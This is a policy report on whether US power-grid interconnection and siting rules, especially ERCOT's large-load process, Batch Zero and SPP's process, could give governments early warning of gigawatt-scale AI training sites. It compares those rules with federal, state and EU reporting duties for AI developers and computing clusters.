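# Power-grid connection and siting rules as a precedent for reporting gigawatt-scale AI training sites

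## Large electricity loads, AI training sites and the question of notice

A large load is an electricity customer so big that the utility must study what connecting it would do to the grid. Steel mills and refineries have been large loads for decades, and data centers, the buildings that house computer servers, now are too. The biggest new ones both produce AI models (training) and run the finished models (inference). The developer of such a site usually has to apply to a utility, wait for the study, obtain land-use and environmental approvals and, in some places, report the site's electricity use afterwards. Regulators designed these steps to keep power reliable and share out its costs, but the steps also create a record of who plans to use a great deal of electricity, where, and starting when. That record could give governments early warning of where companies will train very large AI models.

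### Megawatts, gigawatts and peak demand

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity at a given moment, and engineers measure it in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time. In an example from EIA's *Measuring electricity*, a 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 200 watt-hours. (EIA is the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency.)

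The average American household bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2022, according to EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?*, or an average of about 1.2 kilowatts. A megawatt would therefore supply roughly 800 homes, and a gigawatt roughly 800,000. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that Seattle uses about 1 GW on average. A constant one-gigawatt load would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 0.2 percent of the 4.20 trillion that the United States used in 2025, according to EIA's *Use of electricity*.

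*Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that the American system has power to spare most of the time but runs short on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. Utilities plan around those hours and check them when someone applies to connect a new load. If the utility finds a risk, the customer waits until somebody builds more lines or power plants. The utility therefore most needs to know the site's peak demand, the most power it will ever draw at once.

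In *Information Is Power*, Maksimov (2026) complains that data center operators give the utility a peak demand figure for each connection point, which is enough to size the equipment but doesn't let grid planners model how the load changes over time. Average use is well below the peak. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so a site with 1 GW of capacity would use between 5.3 and 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

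### From the power plant to the customer, and who has a say

Electricity reaches most customers in three stages. Power plants generate it, high-voltage transmission lines (above 100 kilovolts) carry it over long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines take it to homes and businesses. EPA, the federal environmental agency, explains that substations between these stages, which contain transformers and switches, raise or lower the voltage. A very large user may connect directly to the transmission system. Lawson and colleagues find that buying from the local utility is still the most common arrangement, but a very large user may also contract with a particular power plant that delivers through the grid, or build its own plant next door.

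No single American official approves a large load. The Federal Power Act of 1935 divided authority between the federal government and the states, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. FERC states that it does not regulate retail sales to consumers, city-owned power systems or most rural electric cooperatives, and that it does not approve the construction of power plants.

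State utility commissions oversee retail service, and states decide most questions about where power plants go. The law firm Pillsbury notes that regulators have for decades treated even the largest users, such as steel mills, as retail customers and left them to the states, because they consume the power they buy rather than resell it. Regulators came to treat data centers the same way. FERC began to act in this area only in 2026, with orders that the law firm White & Case describes as region-specific reforms instead of one national standard. Counties and cities make most land-use decisions, and NASEO, the association of state energy officials, says local governments in many states handle siting and permitting.

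In much of the country, a regional grid operator sits between FERC and the utilities and runs the transmission system. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia and serves more than 65 million people. The Northwest, the Southwest and the Southeast have no such operator, so utilities there run their own lines.

Texas is an exception. Its grid operator, ERCOT, serves about 90 percent of the state's load over a network that lies wholly inside Texas and is not synchronized with the grids in the rest of the country. FERC's *ERCOT Website* explains that transmission within ERCOT therefore falls outside FERC's main powers over rates and service, and that the state commission and legislature oversee it instead. Texas utilities outside the ERCOT area do take part in markets that FERC supervises, according to Baker Institute's *Connecting Past and Future*.

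This matters because so much of the building is in Texas. Epoch AI covers 15 large AI data centers there, more than in any other state. Henry reported in *Large Load Update* that by October 2025 ERCOT had over 200 GW of proposed demand under study, including 80 projects of more than 1 GW each. Nobody expects all of them to be built, but a federal agency that relied on FERC's ordinary authority to learn about gigawatt sites would miss those in Texas.

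### What an AI training site looks like

The basic unit is the rack, a metal cabinet a little over two meters tall. One standard model from the chip maker Nvidia holds 72 AI chips and draws over 100 kilowatts. That is as much as 100 homes, by Epoch AI's comparison, and about ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack. Somewhat under ten thousand of these racks would use a gigawatt. Developers pack the chips this tightly so that the chips can exchange data quickly.

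Nearly all the electricity an AI training site uses ends up as heat, and air cannot carry it off fast enough. Liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which goes to chillers or cooling towers outside. Rows of chillers make these sites recognizable in satellite images, and Epoch AI estimates the power of many sites by identifying and measuring their cooling equipment.

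The computer halls sit among a substation that takes in high-voltage power and backup generators, usually diesel, for outages. Plans for one data center in Project Rainier, a group of sites for the AI developer Anthropic, include 238 backup generators. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, and about 3,000 people were working there in July 2025.

The largest site in operation in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gave it about 1,037 MW as of 6 November, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. These are figures for "IT power", the capacity that the computers alone need. Cooling and other overhead come on top, so the whole of New Carlisle would need something like 1.2 GW. (Lawson and colleagues put cooling at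 40 percent of a data center's electricity, but that is for data centers in general. Epoch AI's overhead for the big AI sites is much lower, 20 to 50 percent above IT power.)

All these numbers are outside estimates, and they vary. Epoch AI says its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle. Its general overview of the same sites ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW.

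"Training site" is also a loose term. Operators can use the same halls to train a model one month and serve customers the next, divide them among several users, or run many jobs at once. Epoch AI acknowledges that after construction it often does not know for sure who is using the computers.

### Why some want governments to know, and why others doubt it

People who worry about AI itself want governments to know about training sites because training leaves few other traces before a model appears. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, says that until recently governments learned of a new leading model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them earlier. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may one day decide to restrain AI development and will need to have tracked the hardware by then.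 He wants mandatory reports of chip stockpiles, and thinks tracking is feasible for now because relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. Electricity use is an obvious sign to look for because training runs need physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Maksimov also wants mandatory reports, but out of concern for the grid, and proposes that Congress require data centers to report their electricity use in a standard form that separates training from inference. In Virginia, 60 data centers dropped off the network at once after a voltage disturbance, and operators had to cut power plants' output quickly to prevent wider outages.

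There are doubts about whether large sites are the right thing to watch. Barnett wants them tracked but also supplies much of the case against relying on tracking. He collects estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several places. And a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so someone who copies it doesn't need a large site. AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Oversight and Transparency Mechanisms*, which is critical of the industry, reports developers' claims that disclosure would tip off competitors, threaten national security and disturb negotiations over tax incentives.

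The importance of the efficiency objection depends on whom the government hopes to catch. At the slowest of Barnett's rates, a model that needs a gigawatt to train today would need about 12 MW in four years, given the same chips and training time. That is an ordinary load for an industrial customer, so power records are a poor way to find developers who repeat what others have done. They are better suited to finding the developers who reach a capability first, because those developers keep building larger sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It is less certain whether developers will spread training across several sites. In 2025 Epoch AI's best guess was that training at a single site would remain the norm for two more years, but it said this was far from clear.

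Even without legal powers, private researchers already find many of these sites, but they cannot find them early. Epoch AI, for example, lists a planned data center only once construction has started.

### Notice, permit and report

A government can learn about a project through a notice, a permit or a report, which are legally distinct. A notice is a duty to tell an authority before acting. For example, a rule might require a company to inform the government before it starts a large training run, but let it start without waiting for an answer. A permit is stricter, because the company may not act until the authority agrees. Private developers of hydroelectric dams, for instance, need a license from FERC. A company files reports repeatedly, after it has acted. About 3,400 American utilities must report their sales, revenue and number of customers every year in the federal survey EIA-861,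 which Gorski, Brown and Aniti (2024) describe as mandatory by statute.

The survey also shows that a report can be compulsory and regular but nearly useless for finding an AI site. The utility fills it out instead of the customer and reports totals, so a gigawatt data center would appear as a jump in one utility's sales.

Applying to connect a large load resembles applying for a permit, because the customer gets no power until the utility has finished its study and agreed. But the utility is usually a company, and what it learns does not automatically reach any government. The application's value as a warning therefore depends largely on who else can see it.

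### Five tests for any such rule

Whatever its legal form, a rule is only as good a warning as its answers to five questions.

1. How early does the authority learn? Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to a gigawatt. A rule that bites at energization, the moment a site first draws power from the grid, wastes most of that time.
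2. Which sites does the rule cover? Size is rarely the obstacle. Texas counts a load as large above 75 MW, and a federal proposal that FERC took up in 2025 would have drawn the line at 20 MW, both far below a gigawatt. Sites more often escape because they make their own power, or because their supplier is outside the authority's reach.
3. What facts must the developer give? A location and a peak figure in megawatts are enough to design a substation. Someone interested in AI would also want to know who will use the chips, and for what.
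4. Does anyone check? A meter settles how much electricity a running site uses. Before there is a meter, the figures on an application are a forecast by someone who wants to be connected, and no ordinary meter records whether the electricity went into training.
5. What happens to a developer who says nothing, or says something false? Epoch AI puts construction and computing equipment at Abilene at $32 billion. Next to that, a fine of a million dollars is a rounding error, while a utility's refusal to connect the site would leave very expensive chips standing idle.

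## Reporting duties written for AI developers and computing clusters

The United States has tried once to make companies report AI computing sites directly, rather than through the power system. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports about AI models and computing clusters, sets of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one task (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, whether or not they built models, had to report its existence, location and computing power.

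The order also required Commerce to propose a rule making American cloud companies report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model.

### The cluster threshold and the plan for quarterly reports

A model fell under the order if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster fell under it if its machines were in a single data center, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Because the threshold used the theoretical maximum, an owner could not avoid reporting by running the chips slowly.

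At full rated speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. If a real training run gets 40 percent of the rated speed, it takes about a month. The order therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model within weeks. A gigawatt AI site would exceed the cluster threshold many times over, since 10^20 operations per second takes only tens of megawatts with recent chips.

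The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defense. On 26 January 2024, Commerce first sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024) notes that major AI developers and providers of computing power answered. But a survey sent only to companies Commerce already knew about was unlikely to find others, and in September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed an ongoing reporting requirement.

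*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) proposes quarterly reporting to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A company would have to email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, was acquiring or developing a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have to cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to provide any clarification. After filing, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

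BIS also raised the network-speed threshold in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second. It dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, so machines in several buildings on one fast network could count as one cluster.

In one respect, this requirement reached further than any power rule can, because it also applied to American companies' foreign branches, so they would have had to report clusters in other countries. It also called for early notice, though how early depends on what "developing" a cluster means. The first notice could arrive months before work began if the word includes constructing the building, but the building might be nearly finished by then if it means installing the chips.

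It is less clear what BIS would have learned about the site. The proposal required BIS's questions to cover training plans and their security, model weights, safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. The list omits a cluster's location and computing power, which the order had specifically required. BIS could still have asked for them because the list was open-ended, but the drafters were plainly thinking more about models than about sites.

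The proposal relied on written answers, although the Defense Production Act also allows officials to inspect premises. A company that willfully refused to answer would have risked the Act's penalty of a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, though the fine would not matter to a company of this size.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and none of them had to file under the new rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024. Because the duty rested on an executive order, a new president could end it with another. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, by revoking Executive Order 14110 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive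 Orders and Actions* (2025).

### Federal land with conditions attached

Six days before he left office, Biden issued Executive Order 14141, which offered developers federal land for AI data centers on conditions that included disclosure. The Departments of Defense and Energy were each to look for at least three sites where a private company could have a "frontier AI data center" running by the end of 2027.

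The order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), published in the Federal Register, defines a frontier AI data center as one capable of developing, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best of its day. The American Public Power Association described these as gigawatt-scale data centers, but the definition contains no figure for power or computing. It therefore does not go out of date as a numerical threshold does, though nobody can tell from a meter reading whether a site meets it.

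The departments were to ask applicants for a construction timetable, their financing, a security plan and a description of the training they proposed to do at the site. Winners would then sign leases with further terms. They had to:

- report who was investing in the site and in the models that ran there
- follow federal security standards, including for model weights
- sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help it evaluate models developed or run at the site
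- obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour.

Officials reading such an application would have known before construction that a particular building was for training and who would do the training. But the order applied only to developers who wanted federal land, so those who built on private land had no obligations under it.

Trump revoked this order too, on 23 July 2025. The White House criticized its diversity and climate requirements in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The replacement, Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), also offers federal land, along with financial support and faster permits. It covers data centers with more than 100 MW of new load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation,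 or synthetic data generation", but developers don't have to disclose which of these four uses they plan. The order allows officials to publish qualifying projects and their permit schedules on a federal website, but only projects that an agency puts forward.

### Laws that follow the developer or the model

The AI laws that American states have passed since then define their scope by the company and its model. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the original training run.

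Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists what certain developers have to do. They publish a framework for managing risks, and they post a report before they make a new model available to others. They also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents to it. None of these duties concerns where the developer trained the model. (The law does mention a computing cluster, but it is a public one that California hopes to develop, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.)

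New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds these two laws and California's very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois adds audits. New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York will also require large developers to file disclosure statements, which will give the state a list of companies but not of computing clusters.

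Illinois will require annual audits by independent outsiders, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The audits begin in 2028. The duty to have a safety framework also takes effect then, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, above which developers must carry out safety evaluations and let testers try to make the model misbehave (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Article 52 also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. Developers usually know how big a training run will be before it starts, so this is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring advance notice. But the notice is about the model rather than the training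 site, which may be on another continent.

Under Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the federal government asks companies to voluntarily let its agencies examine a new model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Whether the arrangement covers a model depends on a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the arrangement will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short.

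The administration has relied partly on cooperation, but it also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both approaches deal with finished models, whereas under the 2024 proposal the government would have learned of a training run up to six months in advance.

### Proposals to register clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, and researchers there want governments to resume tracking the hardware, much more tightly than before. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward such systems. The treaty would ban training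 runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

To enforce those limits, the treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so this limit is about 6,000 times lower than the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and no utility would treat them as a large load.

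Scher and colleagues set their limits low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and because better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of training can achieve. Governments would find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reports, intelligence work, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips to check how they were being used. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal's drawbacks include leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead in AI, and that the political will for it is lacking today.

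Rahman, at the same institute, recommends pairing any rule about models with a requirement to register clusters that exceed a threshold for computing power, chip memory, or both, in case developers spread their training over many sites.

A government that only wants notice of the largest models could use the 2023 threshold and would deal with a few well-known companies. A coalition that wants to stop everyone needs something like the 16-chip limit, and would have to register universities and mid-sized businesses worldwide.

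### Cost, secrecy and the weak link to danger

BIS estimated that its quarterly reports would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that this was too low because companies would have to involve the people who run their computers, build and test their models, forecast customers' needs and give legal advice. The Chamber divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies and treated the result, 333 hours, as the most BIS expected any company to spend. But 333 hours is the lowest average that BIS's figures allow, since fewer companies would each have to do more of the work.

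Even if the true figure were ten times higher, each of 15 companies would need about two full-time employees, which is a small expense next to a site that costs tens of billions of dollars.

The Chamber wanted annual reports instead. If each report looked only six months ahead, a company could plan and acquire a cluster in the second half of the year and the government would learn of it only afterwards, so annual reports would have to look at least a year ahead. The Chamber also asked for clearer instructions, which is an easier request to grant. For instance, the Chamber could not tell whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported.

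It also asked BIS to keep the reports confidential, store them securely and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. The proposal already provided much of this protection, because the Defense Production Act forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. The ban on publication does not address theft, however. In discussing Executive Order 14409, the Congressional Research Service notes that putting sensitive details of many models into federal systems creates a target for attackers. A list of the country's largest AI clusters would also be a target.

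Secrecy also prevents outsiders from spotting a false or missing report. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a partial remedy, a channel for company staff and third parties to report voluntarily to BIS.

Better drafting could fix most of these problems. It is harder to answer the objection that a large site may be safe and a small one dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues class as near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. That is 4 percent of California's threshold, and a cluster at the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 could complete that training in little more than a day at 40 percent of its rated speed. A far larger site might be used only to answer customers' questions.

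Officials can move a threshold, and the 2023 order told Commerce to update its figures regularly, but this helps only if officials keep the figures current. A test of what a model can do, like the one in Executive Order 14409, is a better measure of danger, but it can't be run until there is a model to test. Officials can see the size of a cluster much earlier, though size is only a crude sign of danger. It is therefore reasonable to use size to decide whom to question, but not to conclude that a site is dangerous. The 2024 proposal had roughly this design, with a short notice first and detailed questions afterwards.

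### What an AI authority would want to know

To get warning of a gigawatt training site and some idea of what it would produce, an authority would need the facts in the table below. The last column covers the three state laws and the EU AI Act.

| Fact | Earlier measure that sought it | Do these laws supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That a cluster exists or is coming, and where | Executive Order 14110 | No |
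| Its computing power | Executive Order 14110 | No |
| When it will start running | Executive Order 14141, on federal land | No |
| Who is renting the chips | Executive Order 14110, for foreign customers of US cloud companies | No |
| Whether it is for training or inference | Executive Order 14141, on federal land | No |
| That a very large training run is coming | Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal | Only the EU, and without the site |
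| How risky the model is | Executive Order 14110 | Yes, in various forms, mostly around release |

A developer already has to give the utility some of the missing facts: the site's location, the date the site needs power, and its peak demand, which sets a rough upper limit on how much computing the site can do.

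## What an applicant must tell the utility, and when

A developer who wants a gigawatt of power in Texas applies to the utility that owns the local transmission lines, and the utility passes the request to ERCOT, the grid operator. Section 9 of ERCOT's Planning Guide (2026) sets out what the developer must submit and how long each step may take. The rules apply to new sites of 75 MW or more and to expansions that add at least 75 MW.

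ERCOT now learns of such projects earlier than it used to. Until March 2022, each utility handled requests in its own area. ERCOT then began to oversee them centrally, but only for customers who wanted power within two years. It dropped that limit in December 2025, according to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), so it also learns of sites that want power more than two years ahead.

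In July 2026 ERCOT replaced the middle step of the process, in which the utility studied each site separately, with a single study of many sites at once. The older process is easier to follow from beginning to end.

### One site, from request to first power

Each utility has its own application, but ERCOT tells developers to expect a fee and detailed questions about the site, including its peak demand and the date it needs power. The developer also supplies a load commissioning plan, a schedule of how many megawatts the site will draw and when. For a 1 GW data center, the plan might show 200 MW in early 2028 and another 200 MW every six months until the site reaches 1 GW.

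Once the file was complete, ERCOT notified every other transmission utility in its region, in case the new site affected their lines. Staff at several companies, but not the public, therefore knew of the project before anyone had studied it.

Under the old Texas process, the utility, ERCOT and any affected neighbors held a kickoff meeting and agreed on what to study, instead of doing a quick screening study. The developer could attend, but had to leave the room when the others discussed confidential information. If everyone used all the time ERCOT allowed, settling the scope took 35 business days after the meeting.

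The full study had three main parts:

- In the steady-state analysis, engineers simulated the grid with the new site connected and checked whether the failure of a line or power plant would overload anything else.
- In the short-circuit analysis, they calculated the largest current that a fault could produce, to make sure the circuit breakers could interrupt it.
- In the stability analysis, they tested whether the grid would settle down after a disturbance. The utility could not start this part until the developer had supplied a computer model of how the site's equipment behaves.

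Section 9 set no deadline for the studies. Reviewing and finishing the reports took another six to ten weeks if everyone used the full time allowed and nobody asked for more analysis. The final report went only to ERCOT and the affected utilities. The developer could request a copy, but the utility would redact it.

The developer then had 180 days to sign the agreements, tell the utility to start building and put up the money. After that, ERCOT could begin to cancel the project. City-owned utilities and cooperatives could instead send a letter confirming that they intended to build and connect the site.

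The utility generally starts construction only after it has the signed agreements and the money. During this time the developer must report material changes, and the utility has ten business days to update the file. A project may need a new study if it moves its connection point, wants power much sooner, or changes its use, as in ERCOT's example of a data center that becomes a hydrogen plant.

Before a site is energized, ERCOT must add it to the model its operators use to run the grid. ERCOT also needs a current load commissioning plan, the results of its stability checks, and working telemetry (live measurements of the site's demand). After that, the utility keeps updating the plan until the site reaches full demand, and must tell ERCOT if it finds the site drawing more than the plan allows.

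The owner of a running site must also supply a new computer model after modifying its facilities in a way that makes the old one inaccurate. Switching the same chips from serving customers to training does not clearly count as modifying the facilities, so ERCOT might never learn of the change.

The public gets only a monthly chart from this file. In it, ERCOT sorts the megawatts into five stages: no studies submitted, under review, studies approved, approved to energize, and energized. In November 2025, most were in the first stage, and the 5,302 MW that ERCOT had seen energized were about 2 percent of the total. Readers can use the chart to judge the scale of demand, but not to find a site.

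### The 69 questions

Data centers and other large loads that run mainly on electronics must also complete a survey. The second version, which ERCOT issued in December 2025, has 69 questions (ERCOT, 2025). Engineers wrote them to find out how a site would behave during a grid disturbance, but several of the answers would also interest an AI authority.

| Question numbers | What the applicant must give | Would it matter to an AI authority? |
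| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | A contact's name and address | Somewhat, though the contact may work for a developer or landlord |
| 3, 9, 10 | GPS coordinates, site plan and drawing | Yes |
| 12, 15 | Target date for first power, and expected load by month or year | Yes |
| 13 | Type of load, with details of new technologies and large equipment | Yes, but the form does not ask about training or inference by name |
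| 14 | Total megawatts | Yes |
| 17, 43 | Generation at the site, other than emergency backup | Yes, because the site may use more power than it takes from the grid |
| 22–24 | Daily and seasonal demand, including how fast and how often it rises and falls | Yes |
| 28, 30, 31 | Type of cooling, and the shares of power that go to computers and to cooling | Yes |
| 39–46 | Backup generators and batteries: size, type, when they start, whether they can carry the site alone | A little |
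| 48–49 | How much computing could move to a data center outside ERCOT if the site lost power, and how fast | Yes, because it points to linked sites |
| 67 | Size and timing of power swings from machine learning or other computing | Yes |
| 20–21, 25–27, 32–35, 51–66 | Transformers, motors, power converters, protection settings | No |

The answers to questions 14 and 30 together give a rough upper limit on a site's computing capacity. Suppose a 1,000 MW site reports that 75 percent of its power, or 750 MW, goes to computers. One type of Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, so the site could power fewer than 7,500 of these racks, or at most about 540,000 chips.

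Question 67, the closest to a question about training, asks how far and how often demand will rise and fall because of the "machine learning computational process". An honest and specific answer could reveal much about the intended work, but the applicant may not know yet, especially if it is a developer without a tenant. ERCOT also lets applicants put off answering some questions until the site is about to enter service, which would be too late for an early warning.

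Nowhere does the survey cover the number or model of the chips, the company that will use them, or the training runs it plans.

### Why Texas turned to group study

Studying sites one at a time works if they arrive slowly and far apart. When engineers studied a site in Texas, they had to include any nearby project that had already signed its agreements and passed certain studies. If another project met those conditions while the study was underway, they might have to start again. Many requests were for 1 GW or more, and ERCOT says that including or leaving out even one project of that size could significantly change another's results. In December 2025 ERCOT tightened the criteria for which nearby projects to include, but repeat studies were often unavoidable because the queue held so many large requests, many of them speculative.

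The replacement, called Batch Zero, took effect on 11 July 2026. ERCOT itself now runs a single system-wide study that includes every qualifying site.

Some sites enter as "base load", which means that ERCOT counts their demand but does not study it again. They include sites that already have power and well-advanced projects with valid earlier studies. A developer could show that a project was well advanced in two main ways, both of which required land and money. One was to have ordered all equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, told the utility to start building, and secured a customer for the site. The other was to have local approvals, such as zoning, and signed construction contracts.

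Less advanced projects are studied as a group. To join the group, a developer needed site control, financial security of $50,000 per megawatt ($50 million for a gigawatt), and an earlier study that ERCOT had accepted or approved at least in part. An option to buy or lease the land counted as site control for this group, though not for base load.

For each project in this second group, ERCOT works out how many megawatts the grid can reliably serve in each year from 2028 to 2032. A developer who wants 1,000 MW might be offered 300 MW in 2028 and the rest in 2032. The amount offered can't fall from one year to the next, and for most large sites ERCOT reduces an offer below 100 MW to zero.

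ERCOT must deliver the study results by 9 April 2027. Developers accept by signing an agreement, and those who don't sign are removed from the process. ERCOT then repeats the study with the remaining sites and has 90 days after the signing deadline to produce a transmission plan.

Batch Zero gives useful warning because it produces one list, with the same information about each project, on a known date. Utilities had to submit their files by 24 July 2026, and no project in the second group could plan to draw power before January 2028, so ERCOT had at least 17 months' notice of every project in that group. But a developer who missed the deadline has to wait for a later study, and the rules set no date for it.

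ERCOT also began to require more disclosures, each of which goes to the utility. Developers of projects that are not yet running generally have to provide:

- whether they have a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could replace or delay this one
- their plans and progress on site studies, such as soil surveys and water supply
- their plans and progress on state and local permits
- the quarter and year of each increase in demand
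- the number, size and fuel of any backup generators, and any limit on their running hours
- how they will obtain power, including from generation on the site.

The developer must swear before a notary that the first three items are complete and accurate. Utilities can ask for updates on the site studies and permits up to four times a year. The permit list would help someone investigating a site find out which other agencies hold records on it.

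Only one route into base load required the developer to swear that it was the end user, or that it had a contract with one for at least five years after the site was due to reach full demand. ERCOT can ask for the supporting documents until April 2027, so in some cases it could learn the customer's name. But that customer might be a cloud company that rents the chips to someone else.

### The Southwest Power Pool's faster version

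The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, created a separate process for what it calls high-impact large loads. These are sites of 50 MW or more that connect above 69 kilovolts, or 10 MW or more at lower voltages. Expansions count too. FERC approved the process in January 2026 and described it five months later in an order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

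The applicant is usually the utility or other company that will supply the site. SPP carries out up to three studies beyond its usual ones, including, if needed, a detailed simulation of how the site's electronics interact with the grid. The main study requires a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit, and the detailed simulation costs another $200,000. The $50 million required for a gigawatt site in Texas is much larger, but it is security for new transmission equipment rather than payment for studies.

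SPP has 90 days for its study, according to comments that FERC cites, whereas Batch Zero takes more than eight months from the utilities' deadline to the first results. SPP also offers a service that can start before the grid is ready for the site's full demand. The customer can use it for up to seven years, but SPP may interrupt the supply.

Faster connection helps developers but can reduce how much advance notice their applications give. SPP reported that large customers often ask for service only months before they intend to start operating. If they can get service that quickly, they have less reason to apply years ahead.

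Once a site is running, SPP may learn more about it than most grid operators would. It receives live measurements, can have the site disconnected remotely, and requires the local utility to install a device that records very rapid changes. Demand may not rise or fall by more than 20 MW a minute unless SPP directs otherwise, so a one-gigawatt site would need at least 50 minutes to go from zero to full power.

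### The federal proposal and FERC's six orders

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting large loads. The proposal was an advance notice, which an agency uses to collect comments before it decides whether to propose a rule. According to Mondaq's *FERC Large Load Interconnection Preliminary Rulemaking*, it covered loads above 20 MW that connect directly to transmission lines under FERC's authority, and called for standard deposits, proof that projects were ready, and penalties for withdrawing. FERC also asked whether customers who agreed to cut their electricity use when the grid was strained could get a study within 60 days.

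A national process would have given large customers in most of the country similar forms and deadlines. PJM (2025) told FERC that local utilities had to remain part of any such process because they own the equipment and know it best. PJM also warned that costs, delays and other complications could prevent the process from connecting customers faster.

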